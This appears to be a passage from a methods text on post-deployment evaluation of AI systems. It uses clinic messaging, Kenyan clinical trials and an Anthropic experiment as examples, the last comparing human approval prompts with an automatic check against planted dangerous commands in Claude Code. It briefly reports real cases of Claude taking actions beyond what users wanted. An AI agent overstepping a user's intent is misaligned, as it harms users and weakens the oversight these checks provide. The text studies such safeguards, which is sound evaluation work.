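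Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after each one has many chances of a false alarm. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues propose avoids this by treating the analysis as a series of bets. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 on each group. After every report, she multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (x − βs)

Here x is 1 if the reporter belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts using earlier reports. If the group's true share of reports is no more than βs, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches K is at most 1/K. With 29 groups and a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, the analyst raises the alarm when a stake reaches 290.

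Dai and colleagues tried this test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. They used β = 2 and grouped people by age and sex. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published analyses that singled out young men came later.

The researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis, but they suggest that case studies by doctors in early 2021 could have provided that clue at the time. In choosing β, they also assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, which the reports alone can't confirm. In a second example, they simulated complaints about mortgage refusals and varied who complained. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports when financially healthy applicants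 complained most readily, and 403 when they complained least readily. In both cases, the first group it flagged had a true risk about 1.7 times the average.

Suppose patients over 75 send 10% of the clinics' messages but 25% of the complaints about replies. If they complain about harm at most 1.5 times as readily as all patients do on average, their risk is at least 1.67 times the average. If they might complain 2.5 times as readily, the complaints don't show extra risk. The clinics should also count each person once, or someone like the doctor with 151 comments could trigger the alarm alone.

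### Handling a report

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents. The clinics can start by putting a report button beside each of the assistant's replies. The pharmacist who noticed that the assistant had recommended ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner, for example, would click it and report on a short form what went wrong, whether it harmed anyone or could have, and whether the clinics may attach the exchange. Patients would get the same button beside the replies they receive, with a note that software helps write them.

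If the user agrees, the software attaches the message, the draft and the assistant's version, so the user doesn't have to describe them and the supplier can reproduce the fault. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. The exchange also contains the patient's information, so only staff who are already allowed to see that patient's record should open it.

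A nurse then sorts the day's reports by severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, but the clinics could manage with three levels and one kind of harm. Severity has to come before the number of reports, so the nurse handles a single report about blood thinners the same day, ahead of forty complaints about a cold tone that can wait until next week.

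Next, someone searches the log for similar cases. Suppose in three months the assistant drafted 600 replies about pain to patients on blood thinners. Twelve recommended ibuprofen or a similar drug, and nurses stopped seven of these. The clinics now know the error rate, 2% of such drafts, and have four more patients to phone. Hospitals often neglect this step. The US inspector general found that hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded, and that even fewer led to improvements.

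Finally, the lead nurse tells the pharmacist what the search found and what will change, because people who never hear back have little reason to report again. But answering each person is not enough if nobody looks at the reports together. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US consumer finance regulator, which passes complaints to banks that must respond. They know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying ones. They also warn against relying on social media to bring reports together. Complaints about ChatGPT's sycophantic update in 2025 spread quickly partly because the screenshots were funny, and a fault that affects only patients with kidney disease would be less likely to spread that way.

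### Estimating how many problems remain unseen

Reports and log review will each miss some problems. If the clinics keep the two searches separate, they can use the overlap between the results to estimate how many problems both have missed. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers also use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

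Suppose that over a year, reports reveal 60 distinct problems and log review reveals 50, with 15 found by both. Each problem is a kind of failure, such as recommending ibuprofen with blood thinners, and counts once however often it occurs.

| | Found in log review | Not found in log review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in reports | 15 | 45 |
| Not found in reports | 35 | ? |

Reports revealed 15 of the 50 problems that log review found, or 30%. If they also revealed 30% of all problems, then 60 is 30% of the total:

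total = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The clinics have seen 15 + 45 + 35 = 95 of these, so 105 remain unseen. A common correction for small samples gives a total of 61 × 51 / 16 − 1, or about 193, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 260.

The calculation requires that every problem is real, that staff match the two lists correctly, and that the set of problems stays the same during the year. The two sources must also be independent, so that a problem's appearance in one doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. This condition is the hardest to meet, because conspicuous problems are easier for everyone to find. The next table shows how 400 problems could produce the same results.

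| | Total | Found in reports | Found in log review | Found in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspicuous problems | 100 | 40 | 35 | 14 |
| Subtle problems | 300 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| All problems | 400 | 60 | 50 | 15 |

The sources are independent within each row, but both are more likely to include conspicuous problems. This makes the overlap large, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many problems are left. The clinics would estimate that 105 remain unseen when the true number is 305.

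The Dutch hospital figures allow a rough check of the formula against a fuller count. Of the 498 adverse events found by the record review, staff reported ten and patients or their relatives reported nine, with one event reported by both groups. The formula gives 10 × 9 / 1 = 90, less than a fifth of the events found. The single match does not prove that the sources were dependent, since independent reports would produce at least one match about 17% of the time. But the example shows that the estimate can be badly wrong when each source finds only a few cases.

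The clinics can avoid creating dependence themselves. Log searches prompted by a report will find the reported problem again, so they must not count towards the 50. Only a review that began without knowledge of the reports should count. If reviewers deliberately skipped anything already reported, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

A third source helps to detect dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. The clinics could use the observer's notes as the third. But a problem that none of the sources can detect, such as a patient's slowly growing reluctance to see a doctor, will be missing from any estimate, so the clinics should treat 105 as a probable minimum. The figure also counts kinds of problem rather than injured patients, and one kind could be more dangerous than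 all the others together.

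## Staged release and experiments with real users

The clinics can learn from reports and logs that dangerous replies are going out, but not whether the assistant causes them, because nurses who write every reply themselves also make mistakes. To measure the assistant's effect, the clinics have to compare similar work done with and without it, without exposing many patients to a tool that may turn out to be bad.

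Staged release means giving a system to increasingly large groups of users and checking it before each expansion. This limits how many people a fault can reach, and each stage can also serve as an experiment. The table orders the methods by how much they expose users.

| Method | Who is exposed | What it can establish | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unseen beside existing work ("shadow mode") | Nobody, since staff don't see the output | How often the output is wrong on real cases | Errors pass a limit set beforehand |
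| Field trial with recruited users | Volunteers doing set tasks | How people respond to the output, including planted errors | The planned number have taken part, or someone is harmed or distressed |
| Small live group | A few users and the people they serve | Whether the system works in the workplace | A serious harm occurs, or a safeguard fails |
| Random assignment | Often half of the users | Whether the system causes better or worse results | The planned sample is complete, or reviewers see clear harm |
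| Full release with a comparison group | Almost everyone | Rare harms and effects over months | Results are worse than in the comparison group |

### Running the system unseen

The clinics could begin by having the assistant draft a reply to every message while the nurses keep writing their own replies without seeing the drafts. Doctors then read 3,000 of the drafts. If one draft in 500 is dangerous, as in the earlier tests, they should find about six. The medical director decides beforehand to stop if they find 12 or more. If the rate is still one in 500, the doctors would find that many only 2% of the time. If it is one in 200, they would find at least 12 about 82% of the time.

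Having the assistant draft replies without showing them to nurses tests it on real messages, including the blurred photos and half-finished sentences that a tester might not think of. But this can't show whether nurses would catch dangerous drafts. It also hides mistakes that build up over several messages, because patients are answering the nurse and not the assistant.

### Recruited users and set tasks

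The NIST pilot with the meal planner and the television application was the first round of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In its planning document, NIST describes field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers began with a session on any topic they liked. They then used applications to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

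The tasks stand in for riskier ones. NIST uses spoilers, which harm nobody if revealed, as a substitute for private or dangerous information. However, an application that keeps a plot twist secret may not protect a medical record as well.

ARIA's results so far are more informative about the method than about the safety of any application. Annotators labelled 508 conversations. In the calibrated labels, NIST counted 49 judgments that an application had broken its rules and 218 that it had not. These counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because some conversations were with people trying to make the applications fail. NIST also warns against comparing scores across the example applications, which did different tasks. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues describe the scoring method in *Branching Out* (2025). It combines annotators' labels and users' answers step by step into an overall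 score. They consider it better suited to describing systems than to comparing them until it can account for measurement uncertainty.

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both helped write NIST's plan for ARIA, propose running trials like these on a much larger scale. Large online panels would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted the tools or gave up on them. Organisations would sponsor shared trials instead of each building its own, and safe substitute tasks would again protect participants. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that field tests are less likely to leak into a model's training data, because nobody can easily anticipate what thousands of testers will type. Schwartz and Waters still have to show that results from a paid panel predict what happens in a particular workplace.

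### Planting dangerous commands in front of developers

The most informative recent experiment with recruited users concerns approval prompts in Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts by default and published its evidence that the check was at least as safe as human approval.

Part of the evidence came from logs, in which users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Because most commands are harmless, the 97% could reflect either careful review or habit. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything out of habit, but it doesn't show that they can recognize danger, since someone can reject a plan because she wants a different feature.

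Anthropic therefore used seeded errors. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it caused no harm.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

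| | Person caught it | Person approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Comparing people with the check requires only the 806 commands on which they disagreed. If they were equally good, each would have caught about 403 of these. The actual split was 800 to six, which is far too uneven to be due to chance.

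The table also shows that a person would have added little to the check. Together they caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Someone designing two layers of protection therefore can't assume that the second layer will catch its usual share of what gets past the first.

Because the true total is known, the same numbers can be used to test capture-recapture, which estimates unseen problems from the overlap between two searches. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137 = 978 dangerous commands, of which people and the check would together have missed 35. They actually missed 110, because the two searches tended to find the same commands, as with the clinics' conspicuous and subtle problems.

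People also did worse in long sessions. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command.

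### How far to trust the approval prompt evidence

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for developers at work, but they would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the check.

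The study also used commands that were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes can be subtler, as when an agent asked to tidy up deletes something the user wanted to keep. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The post concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

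The August announcement doesn't give comparable figures for harmless commands either. Those figures matter because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless, since it would have blocked the harmless ones too.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm. It marked 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

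Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other, so the groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged, because they count harm only among flagged sessions. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, with 63 serious harms in 100,000 sessions each. If the system flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automatic ones, and caught every harmful session, the percentages would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if sessions with the automatic check ran longer and gave the system more to flag. Readers would need the number of harmful sessions among all sessions in each mode to rule this out.

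Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. The check lets Claude work for longer without interruption, which Anthropic promotes as an advantage in its announcement. A result as large as 800 to six shouldn't be dismissed on these grounds, but an independent repetition would be useful because of them, preferably with developers working on their own code.

The experiment is strong evidence that a person's click can be a very weak safeguard, and moderate evidence that the check is a better safeguard for typical users. It doesn't support removing people from the riskiest decisions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

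The 13.6% figure doesn't apply to nurses, who know their work and are responsible for patients, but the clinics can copy the design. By placing seeded drafts at random points in a shift, they can see whether nurses catch fewer after the fortieth draft than after the fourth. They should also include some correct drafts that look odd, because otherwise a nurse who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score.

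### Small live groups

In a small live group, real users depend on the system for the first time. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs a scheme of this kind called AI Live Testing. According to the FCA, the scheme is for firms ready to use AI in live markets, and the technical company Advai helps run it. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and began work with the first in October 2025.

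Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* names seven participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Their uses of AI include helping customers resolve debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The framework covers governance, evaluation methods and live monitoring. Applications for the second cohort closed in March 2026, and testing was due to start in April.

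The scheme has produced guidance but not yet results. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice that draws partly on AI Live Testing. It concentrates on duties to consumers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The evaluation of the scheme is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5*. Examples of practice can help a bank organise its testing, but they are no substitute for knowing how many customers got bad advice, how many got it before the AI was introduced, and whether any firm stopped a test. Firms apply to take part, so even good results may not apply to less careful firms.

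The clinics could give the assistant to three nurses and have another nurse read every reply before it goes out. At least one of the three should dislike the idea, because volunteers tend to be more patient with new software. The group is too small to detect rare harms, but it is good for finding faults that affect everyone, such as an assistant so slow that nurses send their own replies first.

### Random assignment in Kenyan clinics

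Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found almost exactly that fault. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. Many of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When Penda first gave the tool to half of them, observers at the clinics saw that many warnings came too late because the system slowed down under load, which earlier testing had not revealed. Penda rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

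Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report what happened next. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the tool's output. For the others it ran in shadow mode. The rollout lasted from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the first month was for learning and repairs. The study covered 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits. (That is the published total, although the two groups add up to 39,579.)

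A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing who had used the tool. The study reports relative reductions in errors and how many visits were needed to avoid one error. Together, these figures imply the following rates for the main period.

| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
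| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement like this makes a difference harder to find, so it can't easily explain why the tool's users did better.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the calls. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

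### How the logs showed whether clinicians acted

Penda logged the colour of the tool's last response in each part of a visit. If any of these responses was red, Penda counted the visit as "left in red". This meant that the clinician had missed the warning, ignored it or disagreed with it, because if she had changed the treatment, the tool would have checked again and probably turned yellow or green.

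At first, clinicians in both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so those who could see the warnings were behaving much like those who couldn't. Penda would not have known this without shadow mode. It began coaching clinicians, explaining good warnings in training sessions, and showing each clinician how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The share left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which is consistent with no effect, and 12.7% afterwards.

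The colours had some connection with quality. Doctors who reviewed the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those that ended with a red rating for treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green one. But a clinician could clear a red warning by changing either the treatment or what she wrote about it, and either change improved how she compared with colleagues. The reviewing doctors had only the written record, so they couldn't always tell which she had changed. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

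*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after advice from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients noticed little or no improvement.

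The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, so they did little to filter out poor advice. Their training and tool were different from those of Penda's clinicians, so the result doesn't refute the Kenyan study, but better notes don't prove that care improved.

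### A later trial with patients' outcomes

A second study at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI led the trial, although three of the authors work at Penda. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

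Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. This may be because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for other reasons, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with that of the tool. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

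Experts again rated the notes higher with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought only 28.4% of these decisions were justified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so ignored warnings may be one reason for the tool's small effect.

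Some clinicians without the tool may also have learned from it during the first study, which ended four days before the trial began. A configuration error briefly gave some of them the tool, affecting 45 visits. Both problems would tend to make the groups look more alike.

A much larger trial might settle the question, but the size needed is daunting. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 10,800 patients in each group if every patient is independent. Patients who see the same clinician are not, because a careless clinician affects all of them. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by

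1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. With 90 patients per clinician, as in this trial, and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89. Each group then needs about 20,400 patients, and the whole trial needs about 450 clinicians. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues. They and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

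The clinics with the drafting assistant are far too small for such a trial. They could still randomise nurses to study common outcomes, such as how long patients wait or how many seeded drafts the nurses catch. They should fix the sample size in advance. If someone checks the results ten times and stops as soon as a difference is statistically significant, a tool with no effect will appear to have one about 19% of the time, not 5%. Clear signs of serious harm are a reason to stop early, because waiting for the planned sample could injure more patients.

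### After full release

Once everyone has a system, no comparison group remains. The clinics would then have to compare this year with last year, and a bad flu season could make a good assistant look dangerous.

They can avoid this by drawing lots for the order in which their sites get the assistant. Suppose that urgent return visits fall from 10 to 7 per 1,000 replies at the sites that have it, and from 10 to 8 at those still waiting. Something else, perhaps milder weather, probably accounts for a fall of two at both groups of sites. The assistant appears to have reduced visits by only one more per 1,000 replies, and that difference could still be due to chance if there are only a few sites.

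A software company can do the same by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a few months. Anthropic switched some plans to the automatic check in August and left business customers to opt in for the time being. That limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the two groups are hard to compare because large businesses differ from individual developers in many other ways. If Anthropic had switched a random half of the accounts on each plan first and counted serious harms among all their sessions, it would have had much better evidence than it got from the flagged sessions.

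### When experimenting on users is acceptable

Releasing an untested system to everyone also exposes people to risk, and developers learn less from it than from an experiment. That is a good argument for experiments in general, but it doesn't justify any particular one. An experiment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better, the usual safeguards stay in place, and someone outside the project has agreed that the risk is reasonable. Someone who can stop the experiment must also monitor it.

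The three clinical studies protected patients in different ways. In Nigeria, the health workers gave no diagnosis or treatment, and the model's advice never influenced anyone's care. This was very safe, but the study therefore couldn't measure whether the advice made patients healthier. Agweyu and colleagues let the tool influence care, so they asked patients and clinicians for written consent and excluded people who needed emergency treatment.

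In the first Penda study, an ethics committee decided that the clinics' general consent form was enough, because the research used routine records and didn't change the care patients would have received during the rollout. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after it ended. Relying on the general form is defensible for a tool that only advises, especially since Penda had already audited an earlier version on 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But patients who refused consent kept only their records out of the study. They still saw a clinician whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Penda could easily have told them this with a notice at the front desk.

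Shadow mode also has an ethical problem, because the hidden output may contain a warning that could save someone. One patient died in each group during the first Penda study. In the group without the tool, a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and AI Consult produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen. The tool recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings, which were not yet reliably visible. Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

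Two deaths are too few to show which group was safer. Penda could not have passed on every hidden warning, since 40% of visits in the group whose warnings were hidden ended in red. But an organisation can choose a few emergencies in advance, such as chest pain with abnormal vital signs, and send those warnings to a senior clinician at once. This is worth doing even though it makes the comparison slightly less clean.

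Seeded errors require some deception. Anthropic's testers didn't know what the company was measuring, but they were paid and nothing dangerous could run. The clinics can be more open by telling their nurses that some drafts are fake, without saying which. An invented emergency can take a nurse's time away from a real one, so the software should hold back seeded drafts when urgent messages are waiting.

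Experimenters should be most cautious with people who can't easily protect themselves. A company that wants to know whether flattery harms users in distress can give a random half of them a less flattering chatbot than the one they already use. It would learn much the same by giving them a more flattering one, but that would expose them to something it suspects is harmful.

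## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

In October, the doctor again wrote 50 dangerous drafts for the clinics' seeded test. The software held back ten because urgent messages were waiting, and nurses caught 26 of the other 40 (65%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 78%). The clinics had claimed that nurses catch at least 80%, which is above the interval. If nurses really caught 80%, a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time, so the claim fails.

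If one draft in 500 is still dangerous, as in the tests before release, about seven dangerous replies a month now reach patients, rather than the four the clinics had planned for. That same day, the lead nurse assigns a second reader to urgent messages, as agreed beforehand. To choose a lasting fix, she needs to know how far to trust the result and why nurses missed so much.

### Recording a finding

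A finding belongs in the assurance case next to the claim it bears on, with the conditions under which the clinics obtained it and anything that would overturn it. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) records defeaters and their treatment in the case, and bases confidence partly on how many the team has considered and dealt with.

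In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this. Its 16 criteria, drawn from 46 papers, include the source of the doubt, the version of the system, the reasoning, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt another review. They have tried the form on only two case studies, so there is little evidence yet that it improves decisions. The clinics can still use most of its fields.

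| Field | Entry for October |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Nurses catch at least 80% of dangerous drafts |
| Finding | They caught 26 of 40, so the claim fails |
| Conditions | Assistant 3.2 with the model of 28 September; two nurses off sick; more than 15 drafts in about one hour out of five |
| What would contradict the finding | A larger seeded test in which nurses catch at least 80% |
| What would make the evidence unreliable | A second doctor judges several of the missed drafts harmless |
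| What would break the inference | Real dangerous drafts turn out to be easier to spot than seeded ones |
| When to test again | A new model, a new screen layout or a change in staffing |
| Remaining risk | About seven dangerous replies a month until the clinics act |

The three "what would" rows match the three kinds of defeater listed in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024): rebutting, undermining and undercutting. The rows matter even when the result is unwelcome. For example, if the second doctor judged six of the 14 missed drafts harmless, the nurses would have caught 26 of 34, or 76%, and the test would no longer rule out a catch rate of 80%.

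Under the strict rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported until the team refutes each defeater that affects it or accepts that defeater as a residual doubt. Every claim that depends on an unsupported claim also counts as unsupported. For the clinics, that includes the main claim that the messaging service is acceptably safe. The rule suits severe harms, but a team that applied it to every minor doubt would never finish its case.

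### How sources check one another

The seeded test shows that nurses miss too many dangerous drafts, but not why. The clinics' other sources each add something.

| Source | What it can tell the clinics | What they learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | How often | Nurses caught 18 of 22 seeded drafts in hours with at most 15 drafts, and 8 of 18 in busier hours |
| Observation | Why | When the queue grows, nurses stop opening the medication list, which takes four clicks |
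| Reports | What the other sources missed | Two replies confused a mother and daughter with the same surname, an error the doctor had never seeded |
| Experiment | What caused it | Whether nurses catch more when the list is always on the screen |

The log offers only weak support for the clinics' claim, even for the nurses it covered, those with at most 15 drafts an hour. They caught 82%, but that figure comes from only 22 drafts, so the true one could be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. Patients also write during busy hours, which the claim doesn't cover, and the separate claim that nurses rarely exceed 15 drafts an hour has now failed too.

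The link with workload could be misleading, because someone found it by searching the results afterwards, and busy hours may also be the hours when temporary nurses work. The observer's account makes the link more believable. An experiment could test the explanation by showing a random half of the nurses the medication list beside the draft.

Anthropic combined sources in a similar way before it replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Besides the approval logs and the experiment with planted commands, it checked settings files and found that about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Both these rules and the high approval rate could come from careless users or from sensible users running harmless commands, so the experiment was better evidence.

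Agreement between sources is less reassuring if they share a weakness. If the same doctor writes the seeded drafts and rereads the sent replies, both checks will miss any error she doesn't know about. Even good, separate sources may add less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that a team's successful history and a long test without failure together justify more confidence in a product than either alone, but not dramatically more. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, likewise call evidence about process and evidence about outcomes "complementary but incomplete signals". Training records for every nurse, for example, would not offset a catch rate of 65%.

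### When sources disagree

Suppose the override rate rose from 3% to 6% in October while the catch rate fell. The higher override rate would not prove that nurses had become more careful. The two rates measure different things, so averaging them into one score would be a mistake.

The lead nurse should first check whether both figures cover the same version, dates, people and definition of an error, and then which one bears directly on the claim. Here it is the seeded test, because overrides include every changed greeting. Takeovers in self-driving cars, when a human driver takes control, present the same problem. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against treating the takeover rate as a measure of safety, because drivers sometimes intervene for no good reason and sometimes fail to notice a danger that passes by luck.

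If two sources still conflict, the clinics need an observation whose result depends on which one is right. Suppose nurses insist that they check every dose, but the log shows that they seldom open the medication list. They may be checking on paper or with the pharmacist, or they may be wrong about their own habits. An observer would see the checks in the first case but not in the second.

While the question is open, the clinics should act on the more worrying source if the possible harm is severe and the precaution is easy to reverse. A second reader takes up some staff time for a few weeks. If the worrying source concerned only the tone of replies, the clinics could wait.

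### Choosing a response and checking that it worked

| Response | What it could fix | How to recheck it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a second reader for urgent messages | One nurse's lapses | Count the seeded drafts that get past both readers |
| Limit nurses to 15 drafts an hour | Rushed reading | Check the log weekly and repeat the seeded test in the busiest hours |
| Show the medication list beside each draft | Skipped checks | Compare nurses with and without it, chosen at random |
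| Have the supplier improve the assistant | Dangerous drafts | Doctors reread new drafts, including replies to messages the supplier has never seen |
| Stop drafting urgent replies | Patients' exposure to the assistant's errors | Doctors reread replies that nurses write alone, and the clinics track waiting times |
| Accept a lower catch rate | Nothing | The medical director recalculates the harm and decides whether it is tolerable |

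The second reader is a good emergency measure, but she may overlook the same subtle errors as the first. I expect showing the medication list to help more, because it makes the check easier at the times when nurses skip it. The limit of 15 drafts an hour requires enough staff; otherwise, patients will wait longer. Accepting a lower rate can be legitimate, for example if the assistant now writes far fewer dangerous drafts.

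October's result was probably partly bad luck, so November's would tend to look better even if the clinics changed nothing. That is another reason to compare nurses with and without the new screen, rather than comparing one month with the next.

The clinics also need a higher standard for restoring a claim than for leaving it alone. Their alarm goes off when nurses catch fewer than 40 of 50 drafts. But a result of 40 has an interval of about 67% to 89%, so it doesn't show that the problem is gone. Nurses would have to catch 46 of 50 for the whole interval to lie above 80%. If they really catch 90%, they will reach 46 only 43% of the time. With 100 drafts they would need to catch 88, which they would do about 80% of the time, so the larger test is worth the doctor's extra effort.

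### What the catch rate does to risk

Safety cases often rely on an assumed rate at which reviewers catch errors, not a measured one. If a system produces 100 dangerous outputs per million uses, the number that get through depends on the share that reviewers miss, as with the letter tool.

| Who or what checks the outputs | Share caught | Dangerous outputs that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers, as the safety case assumes | 90% | 10 |
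| The clinics' nurses in October | 65% | 35 |
| Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | 86 |

If the reviewers are like Anthropic's testers, the risk is almost nine times what the safety case states, even though the developer's figure of 100 dangerous outputs per million is correct. To bring the risk back down to 10 per million with the same reviewers, the developer would have to reduce dangerous outputs to about 12 per million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 260,000 tests without a failure. Testing the reviewers with a few hundred seeded errors would have revealed the weak review for far less money.

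The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the seeded errors resemble real ones. It also gives every dangerous output the same weight. If reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong doses but miss the fatal one, the average catch rate doesn't reflect most of the harm.

### Checking repeatedly without too many false alarms

An alarm needs a baseline and a tolerable drop. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, express this as a test between two hypotheses:

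H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

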